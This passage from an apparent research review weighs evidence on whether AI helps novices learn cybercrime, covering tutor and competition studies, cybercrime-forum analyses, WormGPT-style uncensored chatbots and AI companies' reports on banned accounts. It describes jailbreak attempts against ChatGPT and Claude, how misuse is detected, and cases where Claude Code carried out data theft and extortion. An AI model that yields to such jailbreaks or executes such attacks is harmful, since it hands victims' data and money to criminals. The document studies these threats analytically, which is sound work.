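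Afterwards she reported that she could do beginner-level tasks alone but might need help with advanced ones, though nobody tested this. The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI either, because 69% of the people surveyed had also used AI tools for security testing. Alias Robotics, which supported the study without funding it, gave the researchers early access to CAI and its documentation, and the cooperation led to a series of online tutorials. The company's involvement is a reason for some caution about a favourable account from a single learner.

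### An AI tutor in a security course

A much larger study, *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026), analysed 142,526 messages that 309 students sent to an AI tutor during a 15-week course at Arizona State University in spring 2025. The tutor used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions to guide students through questions rather than give answers. It had access to a student's files and recent commands but not to the solutions.

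Active users did not get measurably better grades than students who had at most one conversation with the tutor in the same part of the course. The tutor may still have helped. Students chose how much to use it, and if struggling students asked it for more help, that could have hidden a benefit. Some students may also have used other chatbots against the rules.

Only 3.5% of the messages asked for a full solution, while about a third asked the tutor to check or fix the student's own work. In longer conversations, students who asked focused questions completed 90.7% of challenges, compared with 87.5% for those who kept pasting in code and errors and waiting for a diagnosis. The gap reached 14.3 percentage points in the most advanced part of the course, but it was not statistically significant in any individual part. Tompkins and colleagues note that completing a challenge does not necessarily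 mean learning from it.

Of the students surveyed, 57% stopped using the tutor or cut back, most often because it was bad at harder challenges. GPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared, and a current model would probably do better on hard challenges. It could also solve more of them outright, which would make it easier for students to skip the practice.

Competition seems to push people towards letting AI do the work for them. In a 24-hour university contest that Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, many teams meant to work alongside an AI assistant but increasingly handed it whole tasks. Less experienced participants often repeated a request in the hope of a better answer. Yet some who knew little or nothing about the subject used the assistant to learn the concepts they lacked, and solved challenges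 they could not otherwise have attempted.

### Six years of competition scores

Carnegie Mellon University runs CyLab Security Academy, an online training platform whose annual competition, picoCTF, drew 14,286 people in 2026. Kearns, Jones and colleagues compared results from 2021 to 2026 in *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026). Nearly half of active first-time participants in 2026 solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20% to 26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Almost a quarter solved three or more, up from 6% in 2021.

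Kearns and colleagues conclude that newcomers are arriving better prepared. But participants could use AI during the competition, so a good score could reflect either what someone had learned beforehand or what their agent did for them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI overestimated how well they would later do alone. The picoCTF scores could overestimate skill in the same way. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes in 2026, which suggests that at least the fastest teams were using AI to find solutions during the competition.

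Some participants did not know what their agents were doing. Several told CyLab that their agents had found false answers on websites and submitted them unchecked. Some of them were contesting their disqualification, while others wanted CyLab to have the false answers removed. These reports are among the clearest examples of people using AI for security work without being able to judge the result, though Kearns and colleagues treat them as preliminary.

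The more striking claim concerns people who came back. On the academy's website, Kearns and colleagues state that students who returned after AI tools became widely available improved at "nearly half the rate" of earlier ones. The figures behind this are the shares of returning users who moved up the rankings:

- Of 800 people who competed in 2021 and again in 2022, 84% improved their percentile rank.
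- Of 3,824 people whose second competition came after 2023, 41% did.

This "rate" is based on percentile rank, which depends on everyone else's score, so it does not measure how much or how quickly anyone learned. Suppose a student working without AI solves 20 challenges in her first year and 30 in her second. If the typical score rises from 15 to 35 because other people use agents, she falls from the upper half of the table to the lower half. She is then counted as not having improved, even though she has learned a good deal.

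According to the website, the gap also remains after controlling for how long people had been on the platform. That control does not account for the changing ranks, or for the earlier group coming from a single pair of years. Kearns and colleagues treat 2022 as unusual because an expanded beginners' track raised newcomers' results. The competition also shrank from 14 days to ten, and the later group of returning users was probably broader and less specialised.

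They accept that some of these changes explain part of the 43-point gap, but only part. They also argue that a more talented group of entrants would have raised everyone's performance, whereas newcomers rose and returning users fell behind. This argument doesn't work for a measure based on rank, because stronger newcomers push returning users down the ranking even if those users are improving. The analysis gives good reason to think AI changed the scores. It is still unknown whether returning students learned less, partly because CyLab did not record who used AI.

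### Does AI help weaker teams or slow them down?

Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, made a more direct comparison in a three-day competition in November 2025. In it, 120 teams that supervised AI agents and 958 human-only teams worked on the same 36 challenges. Of these, 87 of the AI teams and 441 of the human-only teams solved at least one challenge. The multiples below come from Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*.

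| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams, as a multiple of human-only teams | Speed of AI teams, as a multiple of human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Elite teams with AI had the largest advantage in speed and the smallest in how much they solved. These figures support the idea that AI mainly multiplies existing skill only if speed matters more than how much a team solves. The top tier may also contain only six teams, or 5% of 120. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

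The advantage in solve rate also varied with difficulty, peaking at 3.89 times on medium challenges, compared with 2.4 times on very easy ones and 2.97 times on hard ones.

The headline figure of 3.2 can easily mislead because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged them, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that very few human-only teams solved. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing raises the ratio to about 2.7, but some of those teams may have entered casually and left after one attempt.

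Teams also chose whether to use agents, and those able to set one up may already have been more skilled or more committed. In a later competition for company teams, described in Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75. Hack The Box acknowledges that this does not prove agents caused the better results.

The company's seemingly conflicting claims about beginners can both be true, because one counts solved challenges and the other measures time. Its report calls AI an apparent "Competency Bridge" that lets junior staff solve more challenges, while the headline of Mitchell's article about the same competition said AI "hinders rookies". Mitchell reports that weaker AI teams sometimes solved more challenges but were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.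 As in the RAND trial, the slower times may come partly from teams that would have solved nothing without help, so "hinders" is too strong a word.

Neither finding is specific to beginners, because Hack The Box grouped teams by final rank, not experience. Its "early career" figure of 3.2 is the figure for all teams. Hack The Box also says that junior users produce more "without genuine skill development", but the competition did not test anyone's skill without AI. The experiments in mathematics and programming make the claim plausible. The claim also suits Hack The Box commercially, because its report recommends that employers spend money on AI-assisted training, which is close to what the company sells.

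### Offenders may not need the skill

A teacher wants students to understand their answers, but a fraudster who gets paid may not care about understanding the method. For someone who wants a single result, scores with AI are a better guide to what they could achieve than exams without it, and a tool that does all the work may be more useful than a good tutor. The Arizona tutor tried to withhold answers, whereas an offender would look for a tool that gave them. Evidence from security students may therefore understate how much immediate help an offender could get and overstate how much the offender would learn.

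An offender's lack of skill would still matter when an agent made a mistake, as it did for the picoCTF participants who submitted false answers. It would also matter if a provider closed the offender's account and they could not switch to an open-weight model.

The curious young people the National Crime Agency described have more in common with the students. They may want the skill for its own sake, and some offenders worry about losing it. If the experiments' findings apply to them, they could become more capable by asking a chatbot for explanations, but would stay dependent on it if they only asked for answers. They have no course to finish or exam that bans AI, so they have less outside pressure to do the practice themselves.

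## Cybercrime forums: what offenders say about learning from AI

Unlike students and competitors, offenders seldom let researchers watch them learn. But many of them discuss their work on cybercrime forums, where they ask for help, advertise tools and argue about whether AI is useful. Researchers who have read these discussions since 2023 have found many newcomers who wanted a chatbot to teach them or write their tools, but hardly any who described success.

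Forum posts are good evidence of what people tried and what annoyed them, but weaker evidence of what they learned. Nobody tests the posters' skills, some posters are selling something, and those who find a profitable method may keep it to themselves.

### An archive of 100 million posts

The largest study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, uses CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of posts from underground and dark web forums. CrimeBB holds over 100 million posts, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*.

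The researchers searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. The search terms also included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt", so many of the threads had little to do with AI.

To get an overview, the researchers used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts with similar content. It produced 122 topics, and they picked out 11 that concerned AI. They never counted more than 100 threads a month in these topics. This undercounts the discussion because the method leaves out threads that fit no group, including 43.7% of those on one site's AI boards.

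They then read about 3,200 threads and labelled the themes by hand. They drew 300 of these at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. An AI classifier selected the remaining 2,600 or so because they seemed to involve vibe coding. The classifier's selection would have been misleading on its own, because it was mostly long, technical discussions and missed far more common uses of AI. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. Having read that much, they would probably have noticed newcomers' success stories even if these were fairly rare.

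The researchers also used the classifier to pick out threads in which somebody had overcome a barrier with AI's help, which could have provided a rough measure of learning. It found 106, but its choices between categories were almost always wrong, so the researchers discarded these counts. Their findings about newcomers therefore rest on the judgement of two careful readers, and they cannot estimate what percentage of newcomers AI helped.

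### What newcomers and programmers reported

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that newcomers had successfully used criminal chatbots to learn or to build working tools. People mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking or complained that the code did not work without an expert's help. Some posted their conversations to show that a chatbot would discuss crime, but its answers were usually very general.

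People who could already program were more satisfied. One had tried ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of the other positive accounts also involved ordinary programming tasks, often for a lawful job or a hobby. Experienced users said you had to know what to ask for and how to tell which part of the code had broken.

Newcomers also had the easier option of using ready-made scripts, which forum members sell, or give away once the scripts have become less effective. Someone who can copy a working script gains little from an unreliable lesson in writing one. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with these scripts. This is close to the comparison needed to measure uplift, although it rests on what people said rather than on a test.

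Some experienced members worried about their own skills. One programmer had expected AI to save time on simple, repetitive code, but decided that writing this code had kept their skills sharp. The experiments with software engineers and students give some reason to take that worry seriously.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) reached similar conclusions with different data in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. They studied 163 threads from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, some of which admit members only by invitation or after strict vetting. They judged that criminals' use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". One user said that AI had given beginners "the false impression" that they could write whatever they wanted. A somewhat experienced user on a French forum called AI a huge time saver and was frightened by what a beginner might do with it.

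Neither of these users was a beginner, and experienced programmers have a reason to belittle AI. The user who talked about false impressions also wondered whether this was just an attempt to protect a job that AI might already do better. Scepticism from people who write malware for money is therefore less reliable than scepticism from newcomers who wanted the chatbot to work.

Dupont and colleagues studied a range of forums but reported little about tutoring. They identified learning as a theme and left it out of the article, partly because it came up less often than other themes. They do mention one use close to tutoring, where people discussed rehearsing deception with a chatbot that would judge whether they were ready. This would train a social skill, so it might help a fraudster more than a network intruder. They do not report whether it worked.

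### Company and status

Criminologists have long argued that people learn crime from other people. According to social learning theory, people who spend time with others who commit crimes and approve of them are more likely to offend, because they pick up attitudes as well as methods. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers value a forum's company as much as its information, which fits this theory. One member objected to AI-written posts, saying that people come to a forum for "human interaction".

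Some forum members used chatbots to write long explanations of basic security ideas, hoping to build a reputation with little effort. Others found these posts irritating, even though a beginner might have learned something from them. *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, a January 2025 article by the British security company Sophos, describes a prominent user telling another user that their AI-generated code did not work and was "misleading noobs".

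Forum members also disagree about whether using AI makes someone a skid. They mostly look down on people who hire booters, but Hughes and colleagues found much less agreement about AI. Some called it lazy, while others argued that only a skilled person could use it well, which lets experienced members adopt AI without losing status. In 2026, members of the more technical forums still claimed to recognise AI-written code by its style and treated using it as a breach of their values.

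This is good evidence that company matters to people on forums, but weaker evidence that people need company to learn, because someone content to learn alone from a chatbot might never join a forum. Members complained of falling traffic and an ageing membership, and blamed some of the decline on Google's AI summaries, so some newcomers may already be getting their answers elsewhere.

A chatbot can also provide some company. Sophos found a forum user who claimed to have talked to GPT-4 every day for almost two years because their profession left them isolated. Nobody can verify the story, and one post is little evidence of how common this is, but it suggests that a chatbot, like other offenders, might help a lonely learner keep going.

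### WormGPT and its imitators

In March 2023, a user of Hack Forums, a large English-language site popular with beginners, announced a chatbot called WormGPT. It went on sale in June as an alternative to ChatGPT for what its maker called "all sorts of illegal stuff". The advertisements promised privacy, unlimited text and no censorship. The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed the maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had sold malware before (Krebs on Security, 2023). The programmer told Krebs that about 200 customers had paid.

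He also said that WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, a free model released in 2021, and that apart from its large dataset it was no different from other uncensored AI or a jailbroken ChatGPT. But on the forums he was still telling buyers that it would write malware that nearly all antivirus programs would miss. By then he had begun to block some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, even though customers had paid for an unrestricted chatbot.

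WormGPT closed in August 2023. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, published that November, quotes the closing announcement, which included complaints about media attention and described the product as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Some users were sorry it had closed. Others called it a scam, and one complained that their licence had stopped working.

Hughes and colleagues quote an almost identical statement from an unnamed service, with the wording altered to protect the poster. The statement, which they date to the second quarter of 2024, also mentions GPT-J 6B. It is very probably the WormGPT announcement again, so it should not count as a second developer's admission.

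Imitators appeared within weeks. In 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini examined several of them for the security company Trend Micro in *Hype vs. Reality*. The table combines their findings with those of Sophos and Krebs on Security.

| Service | Advertised price | What researchers or users found |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | €100 a month or €550 a year | About 200 customers, according to its maker; closed after about two months |
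| FraudGPT | $90 a month | Advertisements and demonstration videos, but no proof that it worked |
| DarkBARD | $100 a month | No proof that it worked; advertisement gone by August 2023 |
| DarkGPT | $200 once | Probably a jailbreak for ChatGPT |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | A user who tried the demonstration still got censored answers |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Seemed to need an OpenAI account key, so probably passed requests to ChatGPT |

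Sancho and Ciancaglini thought that WormGPT was probably the only customised model among those on Hack Forums, but a forum user quoted by Dupont and colleagues said that it merely passed requests to a jailbroken ChatGPT. The name stayed in use after the product was gone. In 2025, it came up in 13 of the 50 threads about criminal AI tools that Dupont and colleagues studied, more than any other product. These threads named 27 products in all, 21 of them only once or twice.

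Security companies have sometimes made larger claims for these services. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, argues that subscription chatbots made effective tools available to many more criminals. Sancho and Ciancaglini also concluded that ChatGPT had "tremendously lowered" the bar to becoming a cybercriminal. But their article mostly describes developers speeding up their work and sellers making doubtful promises. It identifies no beginner who became capable by using ChatGPT, so their conclusion was a reasonable guess about what ChatGPT might do.

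It is also easy to read too much into the developer's admission. He was closing the business amid bad publicity and had a reason to play down what WormGPT could do. His statement means only that WormGPT added little to an ordinary model with its restrictions removed. An unrestricted ChatGPT might be a good tutor, and a 2026 model would be a far better one than anything on sale in 2023. The failure of these products is stronger evidence about their sellers than about what a beginner could learn from a capable model that never refused.

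### Signs that safeguards get in the way

In 2023, the Russian-language forum XSS built a chatbot on a ChatGPT model to answer members' technical questions. When a member asked it how to write malware, it refused. It also refused another request and suggested learning about ethical hacking instead. A member then tried to jailbreak it and failed.

Sophos found the same problem among beginners on other forums. They were keen to have ChatGPT write malware, but often could not get past its restrictions. Those who did often could not understand the errors in the code. Sancho and Ciancaglini reported that as OpenAI disabled jailbreaks, users came up with new ones.

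Jailbreaking then seems to have become harder. Hughes and colleagues report widespread frustration from late 2024 onwards, when jailbreaks were increasingly difficult to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Jailbreaks were still a major subject on the forums in 2026, but they had become more elaborate. In the first half of 2025, one user in Dupont and colleagues' sample offered to pay for help with jailbreaking Claude. Forum members considered Claude difficult to jailbreak and thought the Chinese model DeepSeek was more permissive, but Dupont and colleagues did not test either opinion.

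Open-weight models offer a way around the problem, but forum members said they were slow, were much weaker than the best commercial models and needed expensive hardware. That may have changed by July 2026, when Sophos judged in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that open-weight models, like the leading commercial ones, had become useful enough for people to give them engineering work.

Some users also feared that AI companies were watching. One told other members of XSS to treat every chat as if the police had called them in for questioning. A learner who takes that advice will leave out details, and so may get worse help.

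Hughes and colleagues call the evidence that safeguards add friction "compelling". They compare safeguards with attempts to disrupt other criminal services, which make the business more expensive and harder to expand, even though they can look futile because replacements keep appearing. Users' complaints about chatbot refusals are fairly credible, because people who want a chatbot's help gain nothing by pretending that it refused. In its summary of the study, the University of Edinburgh goes further and says that safeguards are having "significant effects in reducing harm".

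Complaints show that safeguards slow people down, but not what those people did next. Some may have given up on the crime, while others may have bought a ready-made script and lost only an afternoon. Prices would be a better measure of how much safeguards get in the way. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge to make sexual images of people without their consent, since the charge partly reflects how hard it is to get an ordinary model to make them.

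Safeguards also have little effect on the help that forum members praised most often. Someone who wants to understand an error message or automate a website can usually just ask, because the request looks harmless. Hughes and colleagues point out that this use may not require a jailbreak.

### Claude spreads in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads from the new period. They again chose most of these with an AI classifier, so the threads they read probably overrepresent discussions of AI coding.

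Forum members who took up coding with Claude from January used it overwhelmingly for general programming to support illegal businesses, and much less for writing attack tools. Newcomers complained a great deal and still needed substantial expertise to get anything useful. More users than before complained about technical debt, the accumulated faults and shortcuts that make software hard to change.

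These complaints show that newcomers were using AI and running into trouble, but not how many others got what they wanted. They may also be a sign of progress, since technical debt is a problem for people who have a working program and want to maintain it. In 2023, many beginners could not get a chatbot to write the code at all.

The researchers also noticed a new kind of disappointment among people who announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from it. This fits the argument that a lack of technical skill rarely holds a criminal business back. It also suggests that AI was helping at least some people finish programs. Hughes and colleagues do not say how many of them were newcomers, or whether they could have written the programs without AI.

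By July 2026, a trade in AI access and skills had also developed. Sophos found people reselling access to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and forum channels for prompts, jailbreaks and malware development. A recruiter who had previously hired developers and call-centre staff was now seeking a skilled prompt writer. Hughes and colleagues also saw more demand for AI skills, and more fraud by people claiming to sell access to Claude.

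Some other users worried that people selling AI tools would take work from those who write malware by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*. If customers do start replacing hired programmers with AI, they will save money on labour without necessarily learning anything. That would support the prediction that agents make learning unnecessary, but so far these users have only expressed a worry about losing work.

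### Would success leave a trace?

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were greatly improving people's skills, there would be signs of it on the forums. Members have long turned useful discoveries into products and tutorials, and anyone who could demonstrate a reliable way to gain skill with AI would win admiration and probably customers. But up to the end of 2025, the researchers found no community working together on prompts for malware, and no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model. Members did openly swap methods where AI clearly helped, such as filling websites with articles to earn advertising money.

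This argument is stronger the more likely successful learning is to leave a trace. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that newcomers are learning a lot from AI, and assumes that guides to learning with AI would appear only if they were. Finding no guides would lower that probability to 17% if such learning produced visible guides 80% of the time, but only to 41% if it produced them 30% of the time.

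For private lessons, the lower figure seems more realistic. A person who learned to fix programs by asking ChatGPT has nothing to sell, because everyone else can ask ChatGPT too. Hughes and colleagues saw this with some simple automated bots. When people asked for these bots, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no market developed. A good enough general chatbot could remove the demand for criminal tutorials in the same way.

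A decline in discussion is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that a method works or that it has disappointed people. Threads about AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that the methods had begun to work. Discussion of criminal chatbots also declined, which they take as a sign of disappointment. Both interpretations are plausible, because people had reported successes with the articles but not with the chatbots.

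Skilled groups may also talk in places researchers cannot see. CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join. Dupont and colleagues included vetted forums and still found mostly experiments, which partly answers this objection for early 2025. But they warn that members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, and that some posters are probably undercover analysts.

Other conversations have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube. Flare Systems, which supplied Dupont and colleagues' data, collected about 150,000 posts a day from forums and marketplaces in November 2025, and more than 240 million Telegram messages. Even if the Telegram figure covers the whole month, that is over 50 messages for every post. Hughes and colleagues reply that forums are still large, active markets, and that a real breakthrough elsewhere would spread to them. A breakthrough probably would spread in time,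 but AI models are changing quickly enough for a delay of several months to matter.

Some offenders have made serious use of AI without advertising it. In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents to develop and test malware, and it later linked the operation to ransomware and data theft. Investigators could establish the AI's role only because the attacker had left the development files on a device they could examine. Members of a ransomware group called The Gentlemen also used AI to write scripts, according to the group's leaked private chats.

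These were working criminals, and nothing in Sophos' account suggests that they learned cybercrime from a chatbot. Evidence of beginners using AI to do more than their training would suggest comes mainly from AI companies' reports on banned users and a few police cases.

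## Reports from AI companies: what banned users asked for

AI companies can see what their customers ask a model to do, which people who study forums cannot. When a company finds customers using its model for crime, it usually bans them, and a few companies then publish what they found. These reports include some of the best-known cases of unskilled people apparently committing cybercrime with AI, but much less evidence about whether the crimes worked or what the same people could have done without AI.

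### How companies find misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes several ways of catching misuse. An automated system banned two of a North Korean group's four accounts before anyone had typed a request, and the group abandoned the other two. A privacy-preserving analysis tool found a Russian-speaking malware developer. Investigators found other cases through their own searches or outside tips. OpenAI (2025) linked some ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

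If someone asks a chatbot for a script and runs it on their own machine, the AI company sees the request and the answer but usually not the attack. Anthropic makes a similar point in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) about political influence campaigns, which it loses sight of once they go live. When an AI agent carries out an attack, the commands and their results pass through the model, so the company may see the break-in. Company records are therefore better evidence of harm done by agents than of harm done by people who followed a chatbot's advice.

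Each company also sees only part of what a person does with AI. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding offenders who appeared to use several models. Someone who asks ChatGPT only advanced questions may have learned the basics from another chatbot, and if Claude refuses a request, the user may get an answer elsewhere.

The accounts that companies catch may also differ from those they miss. Suppose 1,000 beginners ask a chatbot for lessons and 100 skilled attackers use an agent. If the company catches and documents 2% of the beginners and 20% of the attackers, its records will contain 20 of each, although there were ten times as many beginners. Companies could instead catch a larger share of the beginners, because a beginner may state a criminal purpose that an expert would hide.

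### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because there was enough detail to identify the users' methods.

They matched a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods. Most of the help was with preparation. In 574 accounts (69%), people had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, nearly always malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between systems inside a network they had already entered.

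Some users got attack code with detailed guidance on how to use it, which is close to tutoring. But the catalogue classifies methods of attack, so it doesn't show whether these users wanted to understand the code or only to run it.

The analysis mainly covers the misuse of agents, because 80% of the users had misused Claude Code. The researchers selected accounts with plenty of detail. This may have favoured agent users over people who asked a chatbot a few questions, because an agent leaves a long record of files and commands.

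Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three parts.

| Part of the score | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clear the user's intent was, their technical skill, intelligence about them and their efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, with more points for agents and other tools that can automate actions |
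| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and investigators |

Guru and colleagues added the scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, rather than multiplying them as risk formulas often do, because they wanted to catch dangerous activity early. Suppose a user with clear criminal intent makes working malware, but nobody knows of a victim. If the account gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, its total is 60, whereas multiplication would give zero. The score therefore measures how worrying an account looks and, as the researchers acknowledge, does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

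### Why the risk scores rose

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, but they accept that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at finding serious offenders, this share would rise even if offenders as a whole had not changed.

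Their other figures suggest a smaller change in behaviour. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Activity shifted somewhat towards work inside networks, as searches for user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and tool development fell by 12%.

A small change in scores can also move many accounts across a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), a rise of about six points in the average would take the share from 33% to 56%. The jump therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the typical offender became much more dangerous. Anthropic could test the rival explanation by running its newest detection system on records from both halves of the year and comparing the accounts it finds.

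Anthropic's own model, Claude, also did part of the scoring by grading each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Prompts are an uncertain guide to skill, since an expert may write a careless request and a beginner can paste in someone else's instructions. Tool use is even harder to judge when an agent chooses the commands, because Claude may then be grading its own competence as well as the user's. Human experts could grade a sample of the accounts to check how large these errors are.

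The skill grades probably did not drive the overall results. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the accounts' ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original), and the top six stayed in the same order.

### Does skill still separate the dangerous users?

Technical skill had only a weak relationship with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company concludes that AI can now do work for less sophisticated people that used to require technical knowledge.

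If AI mainly multiplied existing skill, the relationship would probably be stronger, so this is some evidence against that prediction. But errors in the grades would make any real relationship look weaker. For example, if the measures of skill and of the remaining risk each had a reliability of 0.7, where 1 means no random error, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.28.

The scoring method may also have hidden part of the relationship. Users get points for clear criminal intent, so a novice who states a plan openly may get more of them than an expert who invents a cover story. The count also includes techniques people used Claude for whether or not they worked on a real target, so a novice could have 16 kinds of attack counted after failing at all of them.

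These figures don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the 832 users would have achieved with search engines, hired tools or another company's model. But the low correlation shows that Anthropic cannot safely ignore a user who seems unskilled.

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, published some of the results in its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Guru and colleagues explain in a footnote that they supplied Verizon with 11 months of the same account data. The two publications therefore have the same selection problems and should count as one piece of evidence on this point.

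### The ransomware seller

In August 2025, Anthropic reported the case closest to the fear of a novice becoming a capable criminal. A person based in the UK had used Claude to develop ransomware and had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a fuller kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding malware from security software $1,200.

Anthropic judged that the seller depended almost completely on AI. They did not appear able to write the encryption, make the malware hard to analyse or fix problems without Claude's help. Yet the company found the ransomware capable in its technical analysis.

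The published evidence that the seller depended on Claude is weaker than the evidence about the malware itself. Anthropic shows some of the seller's advertisements and describes the malware in detail, but includes none of the seller's requests to Claude. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the seller did not understand the code or preferred not to write it. Repeated failures to fix simple errors would be good evidence that the seller did not understand it, but an expert who wanted to save time could also ask for finished code.

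Anthropic also reports no sales or victims. It describes the seller as "successfully marketing" the ransomware, but an advertised price does not show that anyone paid it. Sellers on these forums often exaggerate, as the maker of WormGPT did. The case is fairly good evidence that AI made ransomware easier to create, but weak evidence that AI made it easier to profit from.

Anthropic noticed that the malware became more advanced as the seller kept giving Claude directions. The seller may have learned what to ask for without learning to program. But Anthropic describes the technical competence as "outsourced rather than acquired", so the AI did the work more than it taught the seller how to do it.

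Other malware developers knew more than the ransomware seller. The Russian-speaking developer whom Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool found had a strong understanding of Windows but relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, within two hours of Claude writing it. The submissions came from three countries, which suggests that someone may have been using the malware against victims. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes another Russian-speaking user who knew Windows well and used ChatGPT to debug and improve malware. These cases fit the view that AI multiplies existing skill, so the ransomware seller should not be treated as typical of malware developers.

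### Beginners' questions from fake remote workers

Requests that look like tutoring are easier to find in another case from the same Anthropic report, in which North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at technology companies under false identities. Their salaries helped fund the country's weapons programmes despite international sanctions.

They asked beginners' questions, such as how to check that a programming language was installed, what a line of code meant and how to set up a project. They also asked about office software, workplace emails and the meaning of an emoticon. Anthropic labels its examples as simulated, so they illustrate the requests but are not actual conversations. Work on the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of the activity, and preparation for job interviews, including mock interviews and coaching, made up about 10%.

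Anthropic says earlier North Korean workers had years of specialised training, which probably limited how many the government could send. It believes Claude and other models have removed this limit, because people who cannot write basic code on their own can now pass interviews and do satisfactory work. Earlier public reports of such workers at Fortune 500 companies provide some outside evidence of success.

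The claim of "complete dependency" is harder to accept in full. Many legitimate programmers ask chatbots to explain unfamiliar code. Anthropic was also describing a large number of accounts, whose users may have differed in ability, and some may have been learning. The company could check this by following individual accounts over several months to see whether their questions became more advanced.

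Chatbots are also better suited to helping with this fraud than with most cybercrime. The worker has a steady supply of ordinary programming tasks, time to ask about each one and an employer who pays by normal means. Hardly any of the questions would look criminal unless the worker's identity were known, whereas a beginner planning a network intrusion would eventually need help with something more suspicious.

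### From advice to execution

Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude gave technical advice and also carried out parts of the attacks itself. Some ransom demands reached about $500,000, but Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. The criminal had given Claude a written guide to preferred methods, which suggests some prior knowledge or access to someone who had it.

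By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI directly carried out or coordinated the work in most of the cyber operations it described, which dated from December 2025 to August 2026. Some people still chatted with Claude to get engineering help with making malware or fraudulent websites. Others had it run commands on victims' systems but chose each target themselves. In the most automated cases, groups of AI agents worked for hours or days with little supervision.

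| Operation | What Anthropic reports about the people | What Anthropic reports about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Political hacking in Europe | One French-speaking activist | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | At least two computing undergraduates, one of whom had worked as an intern at a security company | About 50 organisations targeted, with personal data taken from some |
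| Data theft and extortion | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established criminal collective | In one breach, data from roughly 200 customers of a software company |
| Russian espionage | Methods and targets consistent with a state-linked group | More than 20 organisations targeted, with mail taken from at least eight |

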